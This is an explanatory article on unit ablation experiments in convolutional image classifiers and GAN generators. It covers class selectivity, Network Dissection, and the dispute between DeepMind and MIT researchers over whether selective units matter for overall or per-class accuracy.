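# Unit ablation experiments in vision networks and the dispute over single-direction importance

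## Units, selectivity and ablation in image networks

In a unit ablation experiment, researchers switch off one small component of a trained neural network, leave the rest unchanged, and measure how the network's output changes. The method comes from neuroscience, where researchers damage brain tissue in a controlled way and observe which abilities suffer (Meyes, Lu and colleagues, *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, 2019). Between 2017 and 2019, groups at DeepMind in London and at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used it to study what single components do in networks that classify or generate images. Their conclusions seemed to contradict each other.

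### Classifiers and generators

An image classifier takes a picture as a grid of numbers and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. The class with the highest score is its answer. A convolutional network computes these scores in layers. In a convolutional layer, a small grid of weights called a filter slides across the input. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the values beneath them, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and usually replaces a negative result with zero. The results form a feature map, a grid of values that are high where the filter's pattern is present. A layer has many filters, each producing its own feature map, and each filter in the next layer typically takes all of these maps as input. Pooling layers between the convolutional layers shrink the maps, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood.

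*Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) examined Places-CNN, a network that recurs in this literature. The network follows the design of AlexNet, an influential network from 2012, and was trained on 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of scene. Its first convolutional layer produces 96 feature maps of 55 × 55 values. The fifth produces 256 maps of 13 × 13, which pooling reduces to 6 × 6. Next come two fully connected layers of 4,096 neurons each, in which every neuron takes input from every value in the previous layer. The last layer gives one score per scene. The network picks the right scene for 50.0% of test images, compared with about 0.5% for random guessing.

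A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained together, a generator that produces images and a second network that distinguishes them from real photographs. After training, the generator can work alone. It runs in the opposite direction from a classifier, turning a vector of random numbers into an image. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) studied a generator with 15 convolutional layers that turns 512 random numbers into a 256 × 256 picture of a kitchen, with a new vector producing a new kitchen.

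*GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) studies a layer in the middle of a generator by splitting the computation in two. The first part turns the random vector z into the layer's feature maps, r = h(z), and the second turns those maps into the image, x = f(r). Because r is the only input to f, r must contain whatever determines that a tree will appear in the picture. The open question is how r holds that information, and in particular whether a few feature maps account for the tree while the others hardly affect it.

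A unit is one neuron in a fully connected layer or one whole feature map in a convolutional layer. The fifth convolutional layer of Places-CNN therefore has 256 units, although it produces 43,264 numbers for each image. The activities of a layer's units represent each image as a point in a space with one axis per unit. A single direction in that space can be the activity of one unit or any fixed linear combination of activities, such as 0.6 times the first unit's activity plus 0.8 times the second's. The axes make up the unit basis.

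### Early reports of selective units

On 26 June 2012 Google announced that an artificial neuron had learned to respond to cats. Dean and Ng stressed that nobody had shown the network an image labelled as a cat (*Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I.*, 2012). The technical account, *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2011), describes a network with a billion connections that learned from frames of 10 million YouTube videos. The network was an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its own input and so needs no labels. Unlike a convolutional network, it did not reuse the same weights across the image.

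The team then tested each neuron as a detector by trying 20 cut-offs on its activity and keeping the one that best separated the target, such as faces, from other images. The best face neuron classified 81.7% of the test images correctly and the best cat neuron 74.8%, compared with 64.8% for answering "no" every time. The cat neuron thus responded more to cats than to most other things, but not only to cats. Le and colleagues were inspired by an old conjecture that the brain contains "grandmother neurons", which each respond to one highly specific category or even one person.

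Places-CNN was a second, more systematic case. Its training labels named scenes, such as bedroom or art gallery, not objects. For each unit, Zhou and colleagues showed online workers the 60 image segments that activated it most, and asked them to name the common theme and mark the segments that did not fit. Of the 256 units in the last pooling layer, 15 responded to buildings, 9 to people and 6 to lamps, with each lamp unit responding to a different type of lamp. Another 115 did not detect objects.

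The objects with the most units also tended to be the most useful for telling scenes apart (a correlation of 0.84), which made it plausible that the network relied on them. Some earlier work on object classifiers had suggested a distributed representation, in which a concept corresponds to a pattern over many units and each unit contributes to many concepts. The lamp and building units looked more local, though each object had several units rather than a single "grandmother neuron".

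### Two measures of what a unit responds to

Human descriptions of top images are slow to collect and hard to compare between networks, so later work turned to numerical scores. The DeepMind group, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, adapted an index that neuroscientists use for brain cells. They passed test images through the network and recorded each unit's activity, averaging over all positions when the unit was a feature map. They then took the mean for each output class and computed:

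class selectivity index = (highest class mean − mean over the other classes) / (highest class mean + mean over the other classes)

Suppose a unit in a four-class classifier has a mean activity of 4 for cats, 2 for dogs, 0.5 for cars and 0.5 for ships. The mean over the last three classes is 1, so the index is (4 − 1)/(4 + 1) = 0.6. A unit with the same mean for every class scores 0, and a unit that is active for only one class scores 1. Multiplying all the activities by ten doesn't change the index, so it measures how unevenly a unit responds across classes, regardless of how strongly it responds. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is rough, since a unit with a little information about every class gets a low score.

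The MIT group's measure concerns visual concepts, which need not be output classes. For example, a scene classifier may have lamp units even though it has no "lamp" class. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the job that online workers had done for Places-CNN. They first merged five existing image collections into one, Broden, with labels for roughly 1,200 concepts: objects, parts of objects, materials, textures, scenes and colours. Most labels mark the exact pixels that a concept occupies, but scene and texture labels apply to a whole image.

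To label a unit, the method passes every Broden image through the network and collects the unit's feature maps. It sets a threshold that only the highest 0.5% of all values in these maps exceed (1% in the 2020 version). It then enlarges each map to the size of the labelled image by interpolation and keeps the region above the threshold. The method compares this region with the labelled region for every concept and computes the intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in either, with both counts summed over the data set. If the highest IoU exceeds 0.04, the method labels the unit as a detector for the corresponding concept.

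Suppose there are only two images. In the first, the unit's region covers 100 pixels and the labelled lamp covers 80. They overlap on 60 pixels, so their union is 100 + 80 − 60 = 120. In the second, the unit's region covers 20 pixels and doesn't overlap the 60-pixel lamp, so the intersection is 0 and the union is 80. The IoU for "lamp" is (60 + 0)/(120 + 80) = 0.30. The labelled tables in the two images cover 145 pixels, 15 of them inside the unit's regions, which total 120 pixels. The IoU for "table" is therefore 15/(120 + 145 − 15) = 0.06. Both concepts pass the cut-off, and the unit is labelled a lamp detector because "lamp" has the higher IoU.

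The threshold step keeps scores low, so a cut-off of 0.04 is stricter than it sounds. A unit's regions cover about 0.5% of the data set. If a concept fills 10% of the data set, a unit could score only about 0.05 even if every pixel it marked fell on the concept. Bau and colleagues found that a different cut-off changes the number of detectors but leaves the ranking of networks stable.

They checked the labels against human judgement too. For units in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels as descriptions of the unit's top image patches, against 91% of labels that people had written. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%, largely because Broden has few names for the simple patterns that units respond to there. A unit that responds to something outside the list cannot score well, however consistent it is. (The same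 work tested whether rotated directions match concepts as well as units do, which is a separate matter from labelling.)

By 2018 the MIT group was applying the approach to image generators, using a segmentation network to automatically label the pixels belonging to each object in the generated pictures. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) credits Network Dissection with pioneering the practice of matching neurons to concepts, and more recent systems such as *LINE* (2026) use language models to write descriptions of neurons.

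### From correlation to ablation

Class selectivity and concept IoU measure how a unit responds to certain images, but not how the rest of the network uses that response. A unit may be active wherever there is snow but play almost no part in the answer "ski resort", because the later layers give its output weights close to zero. Bau and colleagues point out that in generators, too, a unit that correlates with an object in the image might not cause it to appear. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of research on reverse-engineering neural networks, notes more generally that the inputs that activate a component most give only a correlational explanation.

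Ablation closes this gap by intervening. The experimenter fixes the unit's output at a constant, usually zero, and runs the same images through the network again. Everything else is identical, so any change in the network's output must come from the loss of that unit. Morcos and colleagues clamped the unit's activity directly. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), Zhou, Sun and colleagues at MIT set the unit's weights and bias to zero, which has the same effect when the only step between the filter and the unit's output is replacing negative values with zero.

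Meyes and colleagues trained a network with 20 units in its first hidden layer to read handwritten digits. The intact network classified 94.6% of test images correctly. Ablating one of those units lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, while ablating another lowered it by 1.4. Researchers don't retrain the network between the ablation and the test, because the remaining weights could adapt and hide the damage. In this respect ablation differs from pruning, in which engineers remove units to make a network smaller and faster while keeping as much of its performance as they can.

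Researchers usually measure the effect of ablation in a classifier by the drop in accuracy on held-out images, either over all classes (the overall accuracy drop) or for the class whose accuracy falls most (the max class accuracy drop). In a generator, they inspect the generated image. If trees vanish when a set of units is set to zero, those units were helping to generate them. Bau and colleagues also forced units on to see whether trees appeared.

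A null result is harder to interpret than a positive one. If accuracy does not change when a unit is ablated, the network may not use that unit, or other units may carry the same information (redundancy). Cumulative ablation addresses this in part. The experimenter ablates units progressively, in a random or chosen order, and plots performance as the number of ablated units grows. The curve starts at the intact network's accuracy and ends at chance level when no units are left. An early, steep fall means that the network depends heavily on the units removed so far. Morcos and colleagues repeated the procedure with several random orders so that the result would not depend on any single one.

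A large drop in performance after ablation shows that the network uses a unit, but not what the unit represents. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* raises this as a shortcoming of interventions that zero a neuron and measure performance. *LINE* instead uses an image generator to erase the object a unit is thought to represent from a photograph, then checks whether the unit's activity falls. This tests what activates the unit, whereas ablation tests how the unit affects the network's output. Researchers still regularly use ablation, and *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) groups it with other interventions, some of which replace a component's activity with a value saved from another input instead of zero.

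The dispute began when researchers ablated the selective units that had attracted much attention. Morcos and colleagues argued that a unit's class selectivity is a poor guide to its importance, and that trying to understand networks through their most selective units may mislead. Zhou and colleagues answered that overall accuracy is too coarse a measure of importance, and that selective units matter for recognising particular classes.

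## The case that selective units are no more important than others

The DeepMind experiments started from a question about memorisation. A classifier generalises if it does well on images outside its training set. In 2017, researchers at Google Brain, Berkeley and DeepMind showed that a deep network can also memorise every image it trains on. Two networks can therefore have the same score on the training images and very different scores on new ones. Morcos and Barrett (2018) describe the 2017 result in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, DeepMind's plain-language summary of the later work.

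In a paper presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2018, Morcos and colleagues looked for an internal difference between networks that memorise their training data and networks that generalise. They proposed that networks that memorise rely more heavily on single directions. Their finding about selective units grew out of this idea, because if networks that generalise rely little on any one unit, selective units might be no more important than others.

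### Why memorising should make a network fragile

The argument starts from two networks trained on the same large data set. One memorises the label of each image, while the other learns the structure shared by images of the same class. The second solution has a shorter description because one rule covers many images, whereas memorised labels have to be stored one by one. The memorising network should therefore use more of its capacity, and so more single directions. Disturbing a random direction is then more likely to affect something that network relies on.

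Suppose two networks each have a layer of 100 units, and the structure-finding network uses 20 of them while the memorising network uses 80. If an experimenter ablates five units in the layer at random, the chance of missing every unit in use is about 32% for the first network and 0.02% for the second.

Morcos and colleagues call this a rough intuition and note that it depends on the memorising network using a non-negligible part of its capacity. A huge network that memorised a small data set with a few of its units would survive most random damage. The argument also leaves out redundancy, which can make a network that uses many units harder to damage.

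### Ablation and noise on shuffled labels

They tested the idea on three networks. A fully connected network with two hidden layers classified the handwritten digits of MNIST. An 11-layer convolutional network classified the small photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten classes. ResNet-50, a 50-layer network with shortcut connections between layers, classified ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories. For ImageNet, they counted an answer as correct if the right category was among the network's five highest-scoring categories.

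To control how much each network memorised, they shuffled a fraction of the training labels among the images. Each class kept the same number of images, but a shuffled label was unrelated to its image, so the network could learn it only by memorising. On ImageNet they also left out data augmentation, the usual practice of randomly altering training images, because the extra variety would have prevented memorisation.

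They then ran cumulative ablations in ten random orders. They ablated units from every layer of the MNIST network, but only feature maps from the last three layers of the two convolutional networks. They measured accuracy on the training images because no network can generalise to random labels. Nearly all the curves therefore began close to 100%, which makes them easy to compare. Networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy much sooner than networks trained on the true ones, although those with a larger fraction of shuffled labels did not always lose it sooner than those with a smaller fraction.

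Ablating units tests only the directions that correspond to individual units. To test others, the researchers added random noise to all the units at once, pushing a layer's activity in a random direction. They scaled the noise to each unit's normal variation and gradually increased it. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the only two data sets in this test, the networks with shuffled labels were again more fragile, so their fragility extended beyond the directions of individual units.

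### Networks trained on the same correct labels

Shuffled labels are an extreme case, because a network can fit them only by memorising. It is more useful to compare networks that trained on the same correct labels but generalise differently. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks of identical design on unmodified CIFAR-10 and compared the five that generalised best with the five that generalised worst. The best five were more robust to cumulative ablation.

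To compare all 200 networks, Morcos and colleagues reduced each ablation curve to the area beneath it. The longer a network keeps its accuracy as units are removed, the larger this area. Networks with larger areas had lower generalisation error. When plotted, the networks fell into clusters rather than along a smooth line, as if they switched abruptly from one degree of reliance on single directions to another. The researchers suggest that training may have reached only a few distinct kinds of solution, and point out that the relationship between area and error also held within clusters.

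Besides the random starting weights and the order of the training images, Morcos and colleagues also varied the learning rate across the 200 networks, to get a wide range of generalisation. The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each training step. Morcos (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, found that networks of identical design but different learning rates form distinct clusters with different internal representations. The learning rate may therefore have caused both the poor generalisation and the fragility of some networks, without either causing the other. The pattern within clusters makes this less of a concern, but does not rule it out.

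A measure can be a useful predictor without being a cause, and this one is attractive because it needs no held-out images. Morcos and colleagues tried it on two practical tasks.

The first was choosing hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training. They trained 192 CIFAR-10 networks, two for each of 96 combinations of learning rate and batch size (the number of images processed between weight updates). The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1, was 0.914 between the area under the ablation curve and test accuracy. They then repeatedly drew 48 of the 96 settings at random and picked the one with the largest area. This was the best setting 13% of the time, among the best five 83% of the time and among the best ten 98% of the time. Picking at random would give about 2%, 10% and 21%. On average, the chosen network was about one percentage point less accurate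 than the best one available.

The second use was early stopping, which means ending training before a network starts to overfit. In an MNIST network, the area began to shrink when the test loss began to diverge from the training loss. Loss measures how far the network's scores are from the correct answers, so lower is better. In a CIFAR-10 network, the correlation between area and test loss during training was −0.728. Morcos and colleagues present both results as proofs of principle on simple data sets.

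### Why dropout protects only up to a point

Dropout is a standard training method that, much like ablation, sets a random fraction of units to zero at each step. Morcos and colleagues argued that it would eliminate reliance on single directions only up to the fraction of units dropped in training. They reasoned that a memorising network with spare capacity can store each piece of information in several directions, so that some copy usually survives dropout, but that training does not encourage more copies than this requires.

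Suppose training drops 20% of units at each step and a network keeps three copies of a memorised label. All three disappear together in 0.8% of steps. If an experimenter later ablates half the units, the chance of losing all three is 12.5%, so a network that has memorised thousands of labels this way will get many of them wrong.

The experiment used networks trained on MNIST with dropout fractions of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Dropout made memorising harder, since networks trained on shuffled labels took longer to train and reached worse solutions at higher fractions. After training, all the networks lost little accuracy when the ablated fraction was below the dropout fraction. Above it, the networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy much faster than those trained on true labels, which were about equally robust whichever dropout fraction they had trained with.

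### Later tests of ablation robustness as a predictor

Several groups have since tried to predict generalisation from the damage a network can withstand. Kuhn, Lyle and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness to Pruning Predicts Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, removed individual weights, smallest first, instead of whole units. Their measure, prunability, is the smallest fraction of its weights that a trained network can keep without its training loss rising by more than 10%. Across 324 CIFAR-10 networks, prunability had a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.65 with the generalisation gap, the difference between test error and training error, so it ordered roughly 82% of pairs of networks correctly. A measure that takes more computation, based on the distance of training images from the boundaries between classes, reached 0.81, or about 90% of pairs.

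Much of the 0.65 correlation between prunability and generalisation seems to come from dropout. The correlation was 0.70 among networks that differed only in dropout rate, 0.23 among those that differed only in depth, 0.16 for width, and close to zero for data augmentation and for weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Dropout trains a network to work with parts missing, so it may improve robustness and generalisation separately. Kuhn and colleagues also ran a statistical test for a direct causal link, in which prunability scored 0.03 and the distance measure 0.18. They concluded that a direct link between prunability and generalisation was somewhat less likely.

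The order of ablation also matters a great deal. Zhao and Zhang (2021), in *Estimating the Generalization in Deep Neural Networks via Sparsity*, ranked the units of a late convolutional layer by their activity on the training images of one class. They then measured accuracy on that class while ablating the units, once starting with the most active and once with the least active. When the most active units went first, accuracy collapsed sooner in the networks that generalised well than in the others. This is compatible with the DeepMind result, although it looks like the reverse. If a network that generalises well recognises a class with a small group of units, random ablation will usually miss most of the group at first, while ablating the most active units first removes it immediately.

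Zhao and Zhang turned this into a score between 0 and 1:

ζ = (n₀ + M − n₁) / 2M

Here M is the number of units in the layer, n₀ is the number of ablations that reduce accuracy to chance when the most active units are removed first, and n₁ is the number at which accuracy peaks when the least active are removed first. For a layer of 100 units with n₀ = 20 and n₁ = 90, ζ is (20 + (100 − 90))/200 = 0.15. If n₀ is 60 and n₁ is 50, ζ is 0.55, which means that the class depends on many more units. ζ rose with the fraction of shuffled labels.

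They combined ζ, averaged over classes, with the area between the two curves in a linear formula. After they fitted it to 72 VGG16 networks, its estimates correlated with the true generalisation gaps at 0.979, compared with 0.75 for a method that used distances from class boundaries. This is the best figure for any ablation measure discussed here, but the test was easy because the networks' labels ranged from unshuffled to fully shuffled. The formula must also be refitted for each design and task.

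Bartoldson, Morcos and colleagues (2019) added another complication in *The Generalization-Stability Tradeoff In Neural Network Pruning*. They pruned filters while networks were still training and recorded how much accuracy fell immediately after each removal. Methods that caused larger immediate drops tended to produce higher final test accuracy, although the benefit ran out when the damage became too great. The correlation between stability under pruning and final test accuracy was −0.73 for a VGG11 network and −0.43 for a ResNet18. They think pruning works like added noise, which pushes training towards solutions that tolerate disturbance. Fragility during training can therefore precede good generalisation, and the DeepMind prediction applies only when the network is not trained further after the damage.

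Salah and Yevick (2025), in *Tracing the Path to Grokking*, studied one small network as it went from memorising to generalising. It learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 53, a task on which test accuracy often rises long after training accuracy (grokking). They randomly dropped units from saved copies of the network. After about 1,000 passes through the data, test accuracy had begun to rise, but dropping even a few units reduced it. By about 1,500, the network could lose up to 20% of its units with little effect. The result fits the DeepMind account, but test accuracy is near zero while the network is only memorising, so it can't be used to measure how robust the memorised answers are. Morcos and colleagues avoided this problem by using training accuracy.

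Researchers have also used the area under the ablation curve to evaluate new training methods. *AL2* (2020) tests an extra penalty on activations and reports larger areas for networks trained with it, even at a stage when both groups performed about equally well. The difference may have been an early sign of later overfitting, but it also means that networks with different areas can generalise equally well for a while.

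The idea behind the predictor has held up better for individual images. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023), Maini, Mozer and colleagues gave 10% of training images wrong labels, then searched for the smallest set of units whose removal would change the network's answer for each image. Images with wrong labels, which the network must have memorised, needed only about a third as many removals as correctly labelled ones. Removing around five units, scattered over several layers, was often enough. This supports the claim that memorised answers are fragile but suggests a different reason. The original argument was that a memorising network uses more of its units overall, whereas in this experiment each memorised answer depended on very few.

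Networks that memorise and networks that find structure also differ less sharply than they seemed to in 2018. In multiple cases, *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) recovered information about true labels from the layers of networks trained on shuffled labels. A single classifier built on a layer's outputs could do well both on the shuffled training labels and on new images with true labels. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) studies networks that learn arithmetic from answers, some of which are wrong. It ranks neurons by importance and tests whether the high-ranking ones account for generalisation and the low-ranking ones for the memorised errors.

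No simple measure has reliably predicted generalisation across designs and training methods. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) compared eight single measures by counting the pairs of networks that each ranked in the wrong order, and none did consistently well. In one favourable case, the best measure still got 16.2% of pairs wrong. Sharpness, which describes how steeply the loss rises when the weights change, is closely related to ablation robustness. Morcos and colleagues linked their result to the idea that networks generalise better when small changes to their weights do little harm. Ablation robustness is best regarded as a useful indicator among similar networks, and there is little evidence that it explains why they generalise.

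### Batch normalisation and selectivity

Dropout had not removed the reliance on single directions, but batch normalisation seemed to reduce it. This method rescales each unit's activity to a standard mean and spread over the images in a batch, then applies a learned scale and shift. Morcos and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with and without batch normalisation, four of each. The networks with it were consistently and substantially more robust to cumulative ablation.

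They then looked at what the units responded to. Without batch normalisation, many feature maps had a high class selectivity index. With it, selectivity was much lower, but the mutual information between a unit's activity and the class was higher. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much an observer learns about an image's class from the unit's activity.

A unit's selectivity index and its mutual information with the class can easily move in opposite directions. With ten equally common classes, a unit that is fully active for cats and silent for everything else has a selectivity index of 1, but its mutual information is only 0.47 bits, because nine times out of ten it only rules out cats. A second unit that is fully active for five of the classes and silent for the other five has a selectivity index of only 0.38, but its mutual information is 1 bit, because it always halves the number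 of possible classes. Batch normalisation appeared to produce more units like the second, which led Morcos and colleagues to ask whether units like the first were of any particular benefit.

### Selectivity against damage

The central test, in networks trained on true labels, compared each unit's class selectivity index with how much the loss on test images rose when that unit alone was ablated. If selective units were especially important, the rise should have been larger for units with a higher index.

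In the MNIST network, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage done by ablating it was only 0.095, and ablating many of the highly selective units did almost no damage. In the CIFAR-10 network, the correlation was −0.428, so ablating less selective feature maps tended to do more damage. In ResNet-50, ablating selective feature maps did no more damage than ablating the rest.

The CIFAR-10 figure pools units from all layers, but selectivity increased with depth, while ablations did more damage in early layers than in late ones. When Morcos and colleagues calculated the correlation layer by layer, the early layers accounted for the vast majority of the negative relationship. The later layers, where selective units are most common, showed no relationship, and so no sign that these units were more or less important than others.

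One possible objection is that the class selectivity index overlooks units that carry information about several classes. Morcos and colleagues repeated the analysis with mutual information, which counts such units. Mutual information was also generally a poor predictor of the damage from ablating a unit, although the results were a little less consistent, with some relationship between the two in the very early and very late layers of the CIFAR-10 network.

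Selectivity's failure to predict a unit's importance is informative because another property does predict it. Engineers who prune networks use the L1-norm of a filter, which is the sum of the absolute values of its weights, because removing a filter with a small L1-norm usually does little harm. If selectivity also predicted importance, it should correlate positively with L1-norm. In ResNet-50 the two were uncorrelated, and in the CIFAR-10 network the correlation was negative. This check is indirect, since it relies on pruning research for the link between L1-norm and damage, but it agrees with the ablation results.

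### What Morcos and colleagues concluded

They also concluded that highly selective units might harm a network, since batch normalisation improves networks and lowers selectivity. They warned against studying networks through their most selective units, and extended this warning to activation maximisation, a method that searches for the input that most activates a unit.

These conclusions go further than the central result. The ablations support the claim that a unit's class selectivity does not predict how much the overall loss depends on it, but they offer much weaker support for the claim that selectivity is harmful. Batch normalisation changes many things about training, and lower selectivity could be a side effect that neither helps nor hurts. Settling the question would require training networks to be more or less selective with everything else held constant, which Morcos and colleagues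 did not do. They wrote only that selective units "may" be harmful, and called for further work.

Morcos and colleagues also stated explicitly that they had measured selectivity for classes, not features. A lamp detector in Places-CNN, for example, may be active for bedrooms, living rooms and hotel rooms alike, which gives it a modest class selectivity index even if it responds only to lamps. Morcos and Barrett were less careful in DeepMind's public summary, where they wrote that "cat neurons" were no more important than "confusing neurons" and treated interpretable and class-selective as much the same thing. By that standard the lamp unit could count as confusing, although a person looking at the images that activate it most would understand it at once.

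In the MIT group's earlier work, networks with more concept detectors had done better on a separate task, recognising human actions, which seemed to suggest that selective units were more important. Morcos and colleagues replied that those networks differed in size and depth. A larger network will have more detectors even if they make up the same proportion of its units, and both groups had found that selectivity increases with depth. Morcos and colleagues also cited neuroscience research in which large groups of unselective neurons together carried precise information about a task.

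### Deleting selective units from AlexNet and VGG-19

*Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* (Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues, 2020) reported that some networks did better without certain selective units. The team used AlexNet and VGG-19, both already trained to classify images into the 1,000 ImageNet categories. Each network has two fully connected layers of 4,096 units, fc6 and fc7, shortly before the output. Kanda and colleagues ablated these units one at a time and measured the percentage change in loss on 5,000 images.

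Deleting a unit usually did slight harm, with a median rise in loss of 0.053% for fc6 in AlexNet and 0.023% in VGG-19. Some deletions helped. One AlexNet unit with a selectivity index of 0.96 lowered the loss by 0.051% when it was gone, while the loss of a less selective unit, with an index of 0.71, raised it by 0.293%. Kanda and colleagues also measured sparseness, which is high when a unit responds strongly to only a few individual images. Both measures had a negative correlation with damage:

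| Network and layer | Selectivity index and damage | Sparseness and damage |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, fc6 | −0.43 | −0.51 |
| AlexNet, fc7 | −0.09 | −0.08 |
| VGG-19, fc6 | −0.32 | −0.41 |
| VGG-19, fc7 | −0.10 | −0.13 |

Most of the convolutional layers showed the same tendency. Morcos and colleagues at DeepMind had found a relationship in the same direction, but none in later layers. Kanda and colleagues suggest that differences in design or training could explain the discrepancy. One candidate is batch normalisation, which the DeepMind group used in its convolutional networks but which did not exist when AlexNet and VGG-19 appeared.

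The improvements were tiny decreases in loss, which do not necessarily change any answers. The test images were the five in each category that the networks handled best, so the percentages are relative to a loss that was already low. Deleting a selective unit also usually did not lower the loss. In AlexNet's fc6 layer, 597 units with above-median selectivity lowered the loss when deleted, about 29% of the more selective half of the layer. The other 71% were neutral or useful.

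Kanda and colleagues found that deleting one of those 597 units typically raised the loss for the category the unit responded to most and lowered it for the others. Because there were 999 other categories, the overall loss fell even though the network became slightly worse at the unit's own category. Zhou and colleagues had already focused their reply to the DeepMind paper on this kind of damage to single classes.

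In a last experiment, Kanda and colleagues deleted many units at once and varied the proportion of selective units among those that remained. This time they measured how often the correct category was among the network's top five guesses. Accuracy was highest with a mixture of selective and non-selective units and lower with only one kind. If selective units were simply a burden, the networks without them would have been the most accurate.

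## The case that selective units matter for particular classes

In their 2018 reply to the DeepMind paper, Zhou and colleagues confirmed its central result that ablating a single unit barely changes a network's overall accuracy, and that ablating a more selective unit does no more overall damage than ablating any other. But they disputed the paper's conclusion. Overall accuracy is an average over every class, so it can hardly change even when a network becomes much worse at one class. They therefore measured accuracy separately for each class and found that many units matter a great deal to a few classes.

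### The bed unit

The team trained AlexNet and the 18-layer ResNet18 on two image collections. ImageNet supplied 1.2 million training photographs of 1,000 kinds of object, and Places supplied 1.6 million of 365 kinds of scene. They then ablated one unit at a time and tested the network on new images, 50 per class for ImageNet and 200 per class for Places.

One unit in the fifth convolutional layer of the Places AlexNet responds to beds. Ablating it reduced overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but reduced accuracy on "youth hostel" by 23 percentage points and on "bedroom" by 15.

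These figures are compatible because every class has the same number of test images, so the overall drop is the mean of the 365 class drops. A loss of 23 points in one class lowers the mean by 23/365, or 0.06 points, and the loss in "bedroom" lowers it by another 0.04. Together, these two scenes account for roughly half of the overall drop of 0.2 points.

Other units showed the same pattern. Ablating a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy by 50 points on "waterfall" and also reduced it on "fountain" and "hot spring". In the ImageNet AlexNet, a unit that responds to trade signs on a white background mattered for "ambulance", "tow truck" and "pop bottle". Ablating any single unit in the three convolutional layers that Zhou and colleagues plotted for the Places AlexNet lowered overall accuracy by less than one point. Yet for more than half of the units in the fifth layer, ablating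 that unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

### How much of the largest drop could be luck

The max class accuracy drop is the largest of 365 per-class drops, so it would be above zero even if ablation had no class-specific effect. Removing a unit slightly changes the scores of many images, and some borderline images go from right to wrong or from wrong to right. By chance, one class will lose more correct classifications than the others.

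The size of this effect depends on how many images change, which Zhou and colleagues do not report. For a rough estimate, suppose that ablation changes the result for 5% of images, with gains and losses equally common and spread randomly across classes. A class with 200 images then has about 10 changes, and its net loss has a standard deviation of about √10, or 3.2 images, which is 1.6 percentage points. The worst of 365 such classes will typically lose about three standard deviations, or nearly 5 points.

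The table repeats the estimate under other assumptions. It includes Places with 100 images per class because Bau and colleagues, who later used the same dataset, report that number for its validation set.

| Images whose result changes | Places, 200 per class | Places, 100 per class | ImageNet, 50 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3 points | 4.5 points | 7.5 points |
| 5% | 5 points | 7 points | 11 points |
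| 10% | 7 points | 9.5 points | 15 points |

These are the worst-class drops to expect if units had no class-specific role. The drops of 50, 23 and 15 points in the Places network are far too large to be due to chance. A drop of 10 points is also above the highest Places figure, but only slightly. In ImageNet, a worst-class drop of 10 points would be weak evidence because there are more classes and fewer images in each.

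If the losses in class accuracy were mainly due to chance, the largest gain from removing a unit would be about as big as the largest loss. Zhou and colleagues plotted both for every unit, and the gains were slight. The classes that lost accuracy were also usually related to what the unit responded to, such as scenes with beds for a unit that responds to beds, while the classes that gained had no meaningful connection to it. Chance would not explain this difference.

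A large drop in accuracy for one class could also mean that the class is fragile, or sensitive to ablation in general. In *Under the Hood of Neural Networks* (2020), researchers ablated randomly chosen units 100 times and averaged the change in accuracy for each class. Some classes lost much more accuracy than others. Fragility cannot fully explain the AlexNet results, because removing different units reduced accuracy on different scenes. Meyes and colleagues likewise found that some units in their network mattered to most classes, some only to specific classes, and some to none.

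### Removing several units for one class

For each scene class, Zhou and colleagues next removed units from the fifth layer one at a time, always choosing the unit whose loss most reduced accuracy on that class. On average, accuracy on the class fell by about 28 points after 5 removals and by more than 40 after 10. The intact network is right about half the time, so a loss of 40 points leaves very little accuracy. Removing up to 10 units in random order had a negligible effect.

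Greedy selection probably exaggerates the loss of accuracy. Zhou and colleagues do not describe using separate images to choose the units and to measure the loss, and searching 256 units for the most harmful one will partly select for units that look harmful by chance on those images. Suppose that each ablation changed the result for a random 2% of images, with as many gains as losses. Removing the worst of 256 units would still appear to lower a class's accuracy by about 3 points, and removing five units chosen this way would appear to lower it by about 15. The random-order comparison does not remove this bias, because random choices don't favour units that look harmful by chance. Bau and colleagues later used separate images, so their experiments provide stronger evidence that much of a network's ability to recognise a class depends on a few units.

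### Which properties predict the damage

The team then examined which properties of a unit were associated with large drops. They measured the unit's class selectivity index, its concept IoU, the L1-norm of its weights and what they called class correlation. To compute class correlation, they correlated the unit's activity with the probability the network gives each class and took the highest value.

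Zhou and colleagues plotted accuracy drops as negative numbers, so a loss of 23 points appears as −23. A negative correlation between selectivity and the plotted change therefore means that removing more selective units reduced accuracy more. The table gives the results in words.

| Units with a higher value of | Overall accuracy | Accuracy of the worst-hit class |
|---|---|---|
| Class selectivity index | Less damage | More damage (strong relationship) |
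| Class correlation | Less damage | More damage (strong relationship) |
| Concept IoU | Less damage | More damage (weaker relationship) |
| L1-norm | More damage | More damage |

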